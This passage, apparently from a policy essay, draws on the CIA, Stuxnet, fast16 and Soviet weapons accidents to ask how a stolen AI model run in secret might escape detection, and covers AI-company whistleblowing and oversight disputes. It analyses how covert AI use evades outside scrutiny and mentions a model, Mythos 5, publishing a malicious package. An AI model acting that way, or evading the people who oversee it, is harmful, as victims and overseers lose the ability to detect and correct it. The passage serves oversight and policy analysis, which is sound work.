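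The CIA denied being careless with its informants' lives but did not discuss the system. Former officers told Reuters that the agency had never thought the system safe enough for its best sources, who received custom-made tools. It gave the websites to people it had not fully vetted or whose access was limited. So managers had accepted some risk, but the informants bore it without knowing how little protection they had. The congressional committees held long, contentious private meetings about the losses, and Dorfman has not heard of any official facing consequences. He and other journalists gave the public its first detailed account, and after Citizen Lab's work, readers no longer had to rely on anonymous officials for the technical facts.

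### Stolen hacking tools

The CIA learned that a collection of its hacking tools had been stolen when WikiLeaks announced on 7 March 2017 that it had them. In the agency's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), completed that October, internal investigators said they believed that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in the spring of 2016. They could not be more precise because nobody had been monitoring what users did on the development network. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, over the leak.

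The network had passed its security review and met all the agency's requirements, but its users shared administrator passwords, could see old data indefinitely, and worked without effective controls on removable drives. The team responsible for it had put building cyber weapons ahead of protecting them. The agency let the owners of such systems decide how, or whether, to police themselves. Officials had also missed warning signs that someone with access posed a risk, or failed to coordinate on them.

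The task force concluded that if the thief had given the tools to a hostile state, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It thought the same of the vast majority of data on comparable CIA systems. WikiLeaks harmed the agency by publishing the material, since even the user guides revealed something about how the CIA hacks. But an undetected theft could have done more damage, because the agency would have gone on using tools that an enemy could recognise or copy.

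An intelligence service holding a stolen AI model could suffer the same kind of theft. A one-terabyte model is well within the task force's range. A second thief would have no more reason than the first to announce the theft, so the developer and the service might not know how many copies existed.

The task force's candour counts in favour of internal oversight. Its members blamed the agency's culture as well as the thief, and noted that most of the unit's current managers had arrived after the theft. But they began work only because WikiLeaks had made the loss impossible to ignore. They also recommended stricter limits on who could see the most sensitive tools. Such limits would make theft harder, but in a programme run like the Soviet reactor industry they could also keep safety warnings from people who need them.

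Part of the report became public because prosecutors used it as evidence at a trial in 2020, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report on Stolen Hacking*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. A CIA spokesman declined to discuss it with reporters but said the agency worked to use the best available technology (SecurityWeek).

In a letter to the director of national intelligence, Wyden (2020) explained that Congress had exempted the intelligence agencies from cybersecurity orders that bind other federal bodies, expecting them to do better on their own. His staff used public tools to check for a standard protection against forged email. The CIA had not switched it on, although one survey found that nearly 80 per cent of the agencies ordered to do so had. An email setting is weak evidence of how well the CIA guards its secret networks, but on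 this measure the agencies that answered to an outside authority did better.

### MKULTRA

The CIA's inspector general had more success with MKULTRA, a research programme on controlling human behaviour with drugs and other methods. CIA director Allen Dulles approved it in 1953, and it grew to nearly 200 subprojects. Some of its staff gave LSD to people without their knowledge. The National Security Archive's list of records includes the diary of a federal narcotics agent who ran a house where the CIA tested drugs on unsuspecting Americans. The technical staff justified such tests by arguing that accepted scientific procedures did not reveal the full pattern of reactions, according to an extract from the inspector general's review in the CIA's *MKULTRA/MKDELTA*.

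In November 1953 Frank Olson, a scientist at an army research base, fell to his death from a New York hotel window, nine days after CIA officers secretly gave him LSD. The army later approved an LSD field trial, partly because it had found no evidence that the drug caused lasting harm. The CIA had not told the army that secret LSD testing had caused a death. In a report reproduced by the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy, the Senate committee that investigated the testing also found that the army had hidden its overseas tests from the CIA, which tried to learn about them covertly. The two agencies were running similar experiments and could have learned from each other, but neither would admit what it was doing.

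Inspectors knew something of the drug research by 1957, when they mentioned it in a survey of the technical staff, according to the CIA's *Kennedy Committee Interest in IG Surveys of OTS*. They did not examine it closely until 1963. The inspector general's summary, CIA (1963), credited MKULTRA with "major accomplishments" but called for stronger controls and judged that some of the testing put the agency at too much risk. Elsewhere, he raised the issue of the rights of the citizens involved. The CIA testified in U.S. Senate (1977) that his review led directly to the end of the project in 1964, though some of the research continued under the name MKSEARCH.

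An internal inspector got the project stopped about a decade before the public heard of it, without any involvement from the press or Congress. But the project ended ten years after Olson's death, and the agency did not then track down the people it had drugged, who might have needed medical help or wanted compensation. Olson's family did not learn about the LSD until 1975.

In 1973 Richard Helms, the CIA's director, ordered the destruction of MKULTRA's files as he was leaving office. Two years later, investigators, including a Senate committee led by Frank Church, examined the programme. Their most informative document was the inspector general's 1963 report, an internal review that had survived.

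More MKULTRA files turned up in 1977 because a researcher had requested records under the Freedom of Information Act and some of the programme's financial papers had been stored separately. The CIA said in a memo that the files left the overall picture essentially unchanged and that most of the subprojects were harmless. At a hearing that year, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1977) said it wanted to work out what laws and guidelines might prevent such abuses. The inspector general could end one project, but it took public inquiries to bring about a rule for every intelligence agency, President Gerald Ford's 1976 order not to experiment on people with drugs without their informed consent.

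### Successes and failures nobody hears about

The public knows about these cases because something went wrong, so a history based on leaks and scandals will make internal oversight look worse than it is. If an inspector fixes a fault before it hurts anyone, there is no prisoner to interview and no trial to bring out the report. The custom-made tools that the CIA gave its best sources may have protected many of them, but the agency cannot say so without helping an enemy look for others. Outsiders also cannot check the accomplishments that the inspector general credited to MKULTRA.

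Some failures are also missing from the record. The task force judged that the CIA could have lost data from most of its operational systems without noticing. If Reidy is right, a group investigating the loss of informants left out evidence that embarrassed its superiors. Nobody can therefore calculate from the known cases how often secret programmes fail, or how often their inspectors prevent failures. The agency's files would be a better source, as long as officials do not destroy them, as Helms ordered for MKULTRA's files.

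## Stuxnet: how a secret weapon spread and was found

Most of the CIA's failures became public through leaks, complaints or requests for old files. Stuxnet, a secret weapon that journalists attribute to the United States and Israel, was discovered because it spread to computers around the world. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, built to damage equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz.

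### What the worm did at Natanz

The plant uses centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas very fast to separate the kind of uranium needed for fuel or bombs. Iran's centrifuges were an old design that often broke. Small industrial computers called controllers, made by Siemens, ran the valves and motors. Stuxnet took over these controllers for short periods.

Ralph Langner, a German specialist in the security of industrial equipment, describes two separate attacks in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). The older attack closed valves so that gas pressure rose and strained the centrifuges' rotors, while replaying 21 seconds of earlier, normal readings in a loop so the control room saw nothing wrong. The later attack changed the rotors' speed about once a month. It either raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes, or slowed the rotors almost to a stop and brought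 them back up. Rotors vibrate as they pass through certain speeds, and each pass could break some.

Langner thinks Stuxnet's makers meant to wear the centrifuges out gradually. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 running and another 5,000 in stock, so destroying them all at once would have gained little and made the sabotage easier to recognise. In *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, the New York Times reporter David Sanger (2012) quotes a participant who said the failures were meant to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid". Sanger also wrote that the Iranians fired people and came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted staff inside the plant to report by radio what they saw.

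Officials in the Obama administration thought the operation had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years, but other experts were more sceptical. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010), an American research group, judged that Stuxnet failed if its makers wanted to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded for a while if they wanted to destroy a limited number without being noticed.

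### How later versions spread further

The earliest known version could infect a computer only if somebody opened a contaminated Siemens project file on it, so it hardly spread. The June 2009 version could copy itself over local networks and from USB sticks. The March 2010 version exploited more Windows flaws and carried a digital certificate stolen from a hardware company so that it would pass as legitimate software. Langner suspects that the makers could no longer get the worm directly onto the right people's computers and needed it to spread by itself.

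*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), a report from the security company Symantec, gives the best infection figures. Symantec began monitoring traffic from infected computers to the worm's control servers on 20 July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. The traffic came from more than 155 countries. The true number of infections was probably higher, because Symantec could not count computers without an internet connection, and Iran apparently blocked the traffic in August.

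Symantec also collected 3,280 samples of the worm. Each sample recorded the computers it had passed through, which let the researchers trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The March 2010 version accounted for 69 per cent of the traced infections.

### Did it escape from Natanz?

According to Sanger, the worm got out of the plant by mistake. His sources said that in the summer of 2010 officials told President Obama that an error in the code had let the worm pass from the centrifuges' controllers to an engineer's computer. When the engineer later went online, the worm began copying itself around the world. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2012), Sanger said he and his colleagues "had it backward" when they first thought that intelligence officials had released the worm outside the plant in the hope that it would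 get in.

The technical evidence favours the original guess. Symantec's Liam O Murchu concluded from the worm's records that all the infections began outside Natanz, according to Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014). The Russian security company Kaspersky reached the same view from more than 2,000 samples. Its report *Stuxnet* (2014) identifies four of the five organisations as Iranian industrial automation firms and the fifth as probably Kalaye Electric, which made Iran's centrifuges. The journalist Kim Zetter argues in *Countdown to Zero Day* that the attackers probably chose the four automation firms for their access to Natanz, according to Goodin's *Stuxnet Worm Infected High-Profile Targets Before Hitting Iran Nukes* (2014).

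Kaspersky traced the worldwide outbreak to one of these firms, Behpajooh. The March 2010 version infected a computer there on 23 March, and a month later it spread to what was probably Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. Mobarakeh had connections to dozens of other businesses, and by July the worm had spread from there to companies in Russia and Belarus.

Langner raises a more basic objection to Sanger's story. An infected controller held only the instructions for sabotage, not the code that infects computers, so the worm could not have jumped from a controller to the engineer's laptop. Contractors carrying infected laptops from one client to the next are enough to explain the spread without a programming error.

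The records cover only about 12,000 infections, roughly one in eight of those Symantec counted, and some of the dates may be wrong because computers' clocks were wrong. They show where the worm started but not how far its makers expected it to spread. Kaspersky blames "certain errors or design flaws" for the wide spread. Langner thinks the makers expected and accepted it, since the worm reported the addresses of infected computers back to them.

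Sanger's dates are also hard to reconcile with other evidence. His sources said that new versions struck Natanz after the worm's discovery in 2010 and disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges. Symantec's samples include no version built after April 2010, although the researchers thought a fourth version probably existed. International inspectors had already noticed centrifuges failing at an unprecedented rate in January 2010, according to Zetter's *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* (2014).

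If Sanger's sources remembered the meeting correctly, the president's briefers gave him a wrong explanation of how his government's weapon had spread. They suspected an Israeli modification but did not know whether Americans had been involved. They spoke within days of the discovery, and someone more junior may have known better. But the public correction came from outsiders working from copies of the worm.

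### Who found it, and what each could see

In July 2009 an engineer at Neda, one of the five organisations, complained on a Siemens forum that every PC at his company was showing the same error. He suspected a virus that travelled on USB sticks, because files copied on a CD caused no trouble (Hot Air's *An unprecedented look at Stuxnet, the world's first digital weapon* (2014), quoting Zetter's book). He was right, but no security company identified the worm for another 11 months.

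In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, was investigating computers in Iran that kept crashing and restarting. It found the worm and reported on 17 June that the worm exploited a previously unknown flaw in Windows. The company could see infected office computers but could not tell what the worm was for.

Other groups then contributed according to their expertise. Microsoft published a warning on 16 July and a repair for Windows on 2 August. Symantec's researchers obtained a sample and reported on 6 August that the worm could hide code on industrial controllers. They also found more flaws in Windows, which Microsoft repaired later. Langner, whose team knew industrial equipment, announced on 16 September that the target was Iran's nuclear programme. He says that for months nobody wanted to believe it. The summary of Symantec's dossier, published the following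 February, still suggested the target was a gas pipeline or power plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, which studies nuclear programmes, recognised that the motor speeds in the code matched those of Iran's centrifuges.

Iran's experts relied on this work. A former member of the country's computer emergency team told Langner that the Iranian team had run no tests of its own in 2010 and had been following what Langner's team published.

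The specialists also made mistakes. Symantec's dossier described the valve attack as unfinished code that never ran. Langner at first thought the attack on the rotors' speed had come earlier because it was simpler. Then Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) identified an older version of the worm in which the valve attack was complete. In 2007 somebody had submitted a sample to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs, but no antivirus company had understood it.

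Corrections like these were possible because anyone with the skills could obtain the evidence. Langner says his team downloaded a copy. The makers could not avoid leaving copies, because the computers that programmed the controllers were unlikely to have an internet connection, so the worm had to carry every instruction it would need. Anyone who owned an infected computer had all of those instructions.

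The code did not show who wrote it. The attribution to the United States and Israel rests mainly on Sanger's interviews with current and former American, European and Israeli officials, none of whom would let him use their names. Zetter also holds the two countries responsible, and said so without hesitation on the podcast Darknet Diaries.

### Twenty years without notice

In April 2026 researchers at the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a sabotage tool whose main files carry dates from the summer of 2005. It altered engineering and scientific programs in a computer's memory so that they produced slightly wrong results. The best matches the researchers found for its targets include LS-DYNA, a simulation program used for crash tests, which public reports have linked to Iranian research relevant to nuclear weapons. Fast16 could also copy itself to other machines on the same network,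 because anyone who repeated a calculation on an uninfected computer might have caught the error.

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) reports that somebody had uploaded the malware's main file to VirusTotal nearly ten years earlier, and that even in 2026 only one antivirus program there flagged it as malicious, with limited confidence. The name fast16 had been public since April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked material from the NSA. One leaked file listed software that the agency's hackers might find on a target's computer, and its note on fast16 read "Nothing to see here". SentinelOne connected the uploaded file to the name only when it searched old malware for an unusual scripting language.

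The date on the file is more than 20 years earlier than the public explanation. Programmers can falsify such dates, but this one is plausible because part of the tool does not run on Windows 7 or anything newer. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, thinks a state almost certainly made the tool, and that it was probably the United States. The leaked list is only suggestive evidence, because it was meant to help the NSA avoid clashes with hackers from other countries as well as those on its own side.

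Once the report appeared, other people could examine the tool. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis of the part that tampers with physics simulations, came out within days. Nobody has publicly confirmed a victim, so it is unclear whether fast16 ever spoiled a real project, and anyone whose results it did spoil probably blamed their own work.

These cases suggest that a tool's chance of discovery depends heavily on how widely it spreads. The March 2010 version of Stuxnet was discovered less than three months after its first infection. The 2007 version, which barely spread, went unrecognised until researchers studying the later versions looked for earlier ones. fast16 stayed within local networks and went undiscovered the longest. The comparison is biased because it leaves out tools that nobody has found, but including them would make tools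 that spread little look even harder to find.

### What a secretly run model leaves behind

An operator running a stolen AI model does not need to spread anything, because an agent can work from the operator's own servers. The components that Symantec lists for the March 2010 version of Stuxnet total about 0.7 megabytes. A one-terabyte model is more than a million times larger, and its operator would have no reason to put a copy on a victim's computer. The agent can leave the victim with only a log of its commands and the damage they did.

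Natanz suggests that a secret weapon's effects alone may reveal little about their cause. According to Sanger's sources, centrifuges there began to fail mysteriously in 2008. Iran's engineers could examine the wreckage, and inspectors saw the failures too, but neither group is known to have worked out the cause before a company in Belarus found the worm on computers that were crashing. The centrifuges often broke anyway, so the engineers had an ordinary explanation for the failures. People harmed by a secret model's mistakes would usually have an ordinary explanation too.

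A stolen model could still leave a program behind, like the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, and outsiders could take it apart as they did Stuxnet. They would learn what the program did, and its style might hint at which model wrote it. But while Symantec could run Stuxnet as often as it liked, analysts could not put the stolen model back in the same situation to find out why it had written the program or whether it would do so again.

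The comparison would be closer if an operator put a smaller stolen model inside a drone or other device that outsiders might obtain. Investigators could then recover the weights and test them directly.

A model on private servers is safer than a worm in one respect, because its operator can switch it off, provided somebody notices the need and the model has not copied itself elsewhere. Sanger reports that Obama asked his advisers whether they should shut the Stuxnet operation down. Langner argues that they could not have stopped the attack, because nothing in the worm allowed its makers to remove the code from infected controllers. The makers might have stopped sending new versions, but the versions already inside the plant would have kept running.

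### A weapon designed to limit harm

Stuxnet is also evidence that a secret operator can take care to limit a weapon's damage and spread. It sabotaged only controllers whose set-up closely matched the one at Natanz, so almost all of the 100,000 infections caused no sabotage. It never tried to spread to random internet addresses. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers, and the worm was set to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. According to a SecurityWeek analysis using figures from the security company ESET, Stuxnet infected a tiny number of computers compared with common worms such as Conficker.

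The makers also tested it thoroughly. Sanger reports that the Americans built replicas of the Iranian equipment, partly with centrifuges that Libya had surrendered, and destroyed some of them. They divided the tests among several national laboratories so that even trusted staff would not guess the purpose. An intelligence service might take as much care with a stolen model.

These tests could show what the worm did to a centrifuge, but not how it would spread through thousands of businesses whose networks the makers had never seen. The makers could also change the worm's limits themselves. According to Falliere and colleagues, the April 2010 version differed only slightly from the March one, but one change pushed back the date when the worm would stop spreading through USB sticks. Customers may object when a developer relaxes a safeguard on a public product, but nobody outside this programme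 knew that there was a limit.

There is good evidence that Stuxnet caused little harm outside Iran, because outsiders could take the worm apart, count infections and warn the owners of infected computers. If a service running a stolen model claimed to have been equally careful, nobody could check. The attackers' data on Stuxnet's spread, which must have been better than Symantec's for the early months, has never been published.

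Public analysis could also help other attackers, and Langner lists techniques they could learn from the worm. He notes that the more dangerous of the two attacks might have stayed unknown if the makers had not released the version that was easier to detect. He published his analysis anyway because he thought the owners of power stations and factories needed it to defend themselves, and many were still relying on precautions that Stuxnet had already got past.

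Infection figures also leave out the harm of keeping software flaws secret. The worm used four flaws in Windows that Microsoft had not repaired. Criminals knew about at least one of them, which Symantec later found other malware had used in November 2008. A security magazine had described another in April 2009. Microsoft repaired those two in August and September 2010, after VirusBlokAda and Symantec had reported them. If the worm's makers had reported the four flaws instead of using them, Microsoft could have protected everyone who used Windows sooner.

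## Defectors, leaks and investigators who exposed hidden accidents

Stuxnet was exposed because copies of the worm reached outsiders who could analyse it. Most hidden accidents leave no evidence that is so easy to examine, so outsiders have often depended on someone who knew what had happened and was willing to talk. Five cases from weapons programmes show how long this can take and how little some people gained by speaking.

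### The explosion near Kyshtym

On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plant in the Ural Mountains that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. Its cooling system had failed and nobody had repaired it, so the waste heated itself, dried out and blew up with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT. The wind carried about two million curies of radioactivity across hundreds of kilometres. The accident is named after Kyshtym, the nearest town on the map, because Soviet maps left out the town where the plant's workers lived.

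Officials inside the programme established the cause and removed the plant's director. Within 17 days the authorities moved about 1,100 people out of four villages without telling them why. But they left the 458 residents of another village, Russkaya Karabolka, in their homes for 250 days. The residents received an average dose of 440 millisieverts, more than a person would normally get from natural sources in 200 years.

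Rumours of the Kyshtym accident got out quickly. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982) notes that a Copenhagen newspaper reported a "catastrophic accident" in April 1958, less than seven months after it happened, and linked it to weapons tests. An Austrian newspaper followed in 1959. Few people took any notice until November 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned the explosion in a New Scientist article, *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976). The article was mainly about how Soviet scientists had fallen out with their government, and Medvedev did not know that Western experts had not heard of the accident.

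The Soviet government said nothing, and the strongest denials came from the West. Sir John Hill, chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, called the story "a figment of the imagination", according to Patterson (1979), a review of the book Medvedev wrote in reply. The physicist Edward Teller and the director of Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, also dismissed it and demanded concrete evidence.

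Medvedev found evidence in Soviet scientific journals. In 1958 his old professor had invited him to study the effects of radioactivity at a secret site in the region, but he refused because he would not have been free to publish. He knew the names of colleagues who had accepted. Their work disappeared from the journals until the late 1960s, when censors began to allow papers on supposedly experimental contamination at unnamed places. Medvedev showed that no responsible scientist would have contaminated so much land and water for an experiment, and he worked out where the sites were from the plants and animals in the papers. One such study had come up at a 1971 conference in Geneva, in a session chaired by Sir John Hill, but nobody asked a question about it.

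Others supported him. Lev Tumerman, a scientist who had emigrated to Israel, described driving past the chimneys of destroyed houses in 1960, on a road with signs against stopping. He separated what he had seen from what local people had told him about an explosion. The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'* reported that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee then reviewed more than 150 Soviet papers and concluded that a major airborne release had occurred in the winter of 1957–58.

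The CIA had also received reports years earlier. A 1977 newspaper article, *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, quotes a source in the agency's files who described an explosion that shook buildings and left red dust on the leaves, which then curled up and fell. The files contained confused accounts of two incidents three years apart, so the agency may not have known what had happened. But it had kept the reports from the public, and critics suspected it of protecting the American nuclear industry, which also had to store dangerous waste.

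As late as 1982, Soran and Stillman of Los Alamos, writing for the US Department of Energy, agreed that the land was contaminated but rejected the claim that an explosion had caused it. They blamed years of careless dumping in the Techa River and acid fumes from the plant's chimney. They were right about the river, into which Mayak had released more radioactivity than the explosion later spread downwind. Medvedev had also made mistakes, dating the accident to 1958 and attributing the chemical explosion to nuclear reactions.

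The Soviet government confirmed the accident in 1989, when it was releasing many old secrets. Russia passed a law in 1993 to compensate people whom the plant had exposed to radiation. Much earlier, according to Medvedev, the accident had so alarmed Soviet nuclear scientists that they quietly made the government allow proper research on genetics in medicine and radiation biology, which Trofim Lysenko, Khrushchev's favourite biologist, had suppressed. The scientists acted only after doctors had found that they did not know how to treat the victims.

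### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Reports reached émigré and Western newspapers within a year, and the United States blamed an accident at a Soviet germ weapons plant. Soviet officials replied that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. This was plausible because anthrax is a disease of livestock and the region had seen outbreaks before. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their case in the United States and convinced many Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. American claims about Soviet weapons had also lost some credibility, because Meselson and others had shown that "yellow rain", supposedly a poison used by Soviet allies in South-East Asia, was probably bee droppings.

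Defectors convinced governments before they convinced the public. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a research institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described Biopreparat, a large network of apparently civilian institutes that was developing germ weapons. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leadership in private and sent inspectors to several sites in 1991, but the public heard about Pasechnik only later. People who pass a secret to a rival government's intelligence service may prompt action without warning others in danger.

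Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted in May 1992 that the military had caused it. Later that year Biopreparat's deputy head, now known as Ken Alibek, left for the United States. In his book Biohazard (1999), Alibek wrote that a worker had removed a clogged air filter and left a note, but a supervisor had not copied it into the log, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter.

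Meselson then went to Sverdlovsk to investigate. His team identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, and traced where they had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a strip about four kilometres long running south from the military site. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson's team published its conclusion in Science in 1994, 15 years after the accident. Alibek, who had heard the story from others, dated the mistake to the previous Friday, so again an insider's account was right about the main facts but doubtful on the details.

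Some patients fell ill up to six weeks after the release. Antibiotics can prevent anthrax in people who take them soon after breathing in spores, so an immediate warning from the military could have saved lives. Health officials handed out antibiotics and vaccine from mid-April, but they had the wrong explanation for the outbreak. In September 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow mutual visits to biological sites. The visits ended within a few years, and foreign inspectors never got into the military laboratory at Sverdlovsk.

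### The chemist who wrote about Novichok

Vil Mirzayanov worked at a Moscow institute that developed a new group of Soviet nerve agents, later known as Novichok. His job was to make sure foreign spies could not detect the work from traces in the air or water, and he found poisons outside the institute at levels far above the safety limit. In May 1987 a faulty ventilation hood exposed his colleague Andrei Zheleznyakov, who lost consciousness and never fully recovered.

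In September 1992 Mirzayanov and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, described the programme in the newspaper Moscow News. Zheleznyakov told a Russian magazine about his accident the same year. The security service arrested Mirzayanov in October. Officials denied that Russia was still developing such weapons, but prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets. They dropped the case in 1994 after protests at home and abroad, and he later emigrated to the United States.

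His warning had little effect on the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in January 1993, did not list these agents among the chemicals that governments must declare. Its members added them only in 2019, after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Russia still denied that a programme called Novichok had ever existed.

### Two cases in countries with a free press

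At Rocky Flats, the plutonium plant near Denver, engineer Jim Stone warned in 1982 that a plan to mix toxic sludge with cement would not work. The contractor, Rockwell, went ahead and by 1986 knew many of the blocks were too soft. Stone lost his job that year, and in 1987 he took his allegations about the plant to the FBI. Before raiding the plant in June 1989, the FBI used an aircraft with an infrared camera to look for illegal waste burning at night. Until the raid, the government and Rockwell had said the plant was safe. A jury later found that Rockwell had made false claims to the government, and Stone stood to receive a share of the money. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that he was not entitled to it, because he had predicted the soft blocks for the wrong reason and so was not the original source of the information.

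William McNeilly, a young engineering technician on Britain's nuclear submarines, published a report in May 2015, a few weeks after returning from patrol. He alleged lax security checks, fire hazards and failed tests of the submarine's ability to launch its Trident missiles. He then turned himself in to the police. Later that month, the defence secretary told Parliament that most of the claims were wrong or came from a partial understanding of what McNeilly had seen, and that the others concerned known events. The navy discharged McNeilly without prosecuting him. The ministry may well have been right, since he was a junior sailor with little experience at sea, but outsiders could not check.

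### How long exposure took

| Case | When it happened | First detailed public account | Official admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym explosion | 1957 | 1976 (19 years) | 1989 (32 years) |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax | 1979 | 1980 (1 year) | 1992 (13 years) |
| Novichok laboratory accident | 1987 | 1992 (5 years) | None |
| Soft waste blocks at Rocky Flats | 1986 | 1989 (3 years) | 1992 guilty plea (6 years) |
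| Alleged Trident faults | 2015 | 2015 (months) | None |

Rumours of both Soviet accidents reached foreign newspapers within a year. Establishing the truth took much longer, and the government admitted what had happened only as the Soviet system opened up or after it collapsed. Medvedev and Alibek told their stories from abroad, while Mirzayanov spoke out at home, but only after Soviet censorship had ended.

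As with the CIA's failures, the table includes only cases that somebody exposed, so it understates the delays. Suppose every hidden accident eventually comes out, after 20 years on average, with the same chance in each year. Only 22 per cent would be public after five years (1 − e^(−5/20)), so anyone counting recent accidents would miss most of them. In reality, some never come out. Delay would matter even more for AI, because an operator would probably have replaced a stolen model long before a warning arrived ten years late.

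Investigators eventually settled the two Soviet cases with physical evidence, by measuring the effects of strontium on trees and finding anthrax in old tissue samples. A defector who said that a stolen AI model had caused an accident might have nothing to show except computer logs, which are easy to forge.

### Warnings from inside AI companies

Some employees of AI developers have warned about theft. The Indian Express, carrying a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI staff raised concerns about security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said these workers thought foreign governments could get sensitive information with relative ease, and some concluded managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI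 replied that it keeps model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls.

In 2023 OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with board members after a hacker had taken details about GPT-4 from the company's internal messages. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the memo was a major reason, which the company denied. In July 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to get into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there into the company's main code repository. The next month OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Managers probably acted on the staff warnings, by then more than three years old, only because of the summer's break-ins, including the one at Hugging Face.

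Secrecy agreements have also discouraged people from speaking. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in an open letter for a right to warn the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, so they did not help these employees, who feared risks that were not yet illegal.

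### Legal protection in 2026

A California law in force since January 2026 fills part of this gap. It bars large AI developers from punishing staff responsible for managing serious risks if they report a substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026.

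The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it covers contractors and former employees as well as current ones. It would protect them when they report a company's failure to respond to a specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. It would also protect reports of security lapses that might let a foreign government acquire the company's technology, including warnings that a model is easy to steal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to hurry it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

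### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. All three had pressed the company to keep its models' written reasoning readable, because staff had used it to find out what the agents had done.

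OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking secrets about the design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on METR's investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked to see their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press, and the three deny sharing any with outsiders.

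Korbak says managers told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove her access to it nearly a year earlier.

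OpenAI says it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations beyond those the researchers had discussed in public. It has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting model designs, and a safety researcher who leaked them could help a thief. But the dismissals may frighten colleagues whichever account is right. In an open letter quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers warned that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak".

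KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they also feared OpenAI would use the case as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI has not done so. It has since announced that it ran a pilot in which METR and Redwood staff worked inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had removed some of the findings METR could share. The dispute shows a limit of the California law, which does not list outside evaluators among the people staff may safely tell.

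### Staff of a foreign security service

These protections work only where a court can order the employer to compensate or rehire a whistleblower. An American court cannot do that to a foreign intelligence service, and the service's own government would probably treat a report to California's attorney general as espionage. Even within the United States, an intelligence contractor such as John Reidy, who warned the CIA about the websites it used to communicate with informants, could wait years for a decision on his complaint.

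The law would help more if the thief were a company. Since 2016 American law has protected employees who report a suspected crime by confidentially giving trade secrets to the government or a lawyer. This law could protect an engineer who realised that her employer was running a stolen model and reported it that way.

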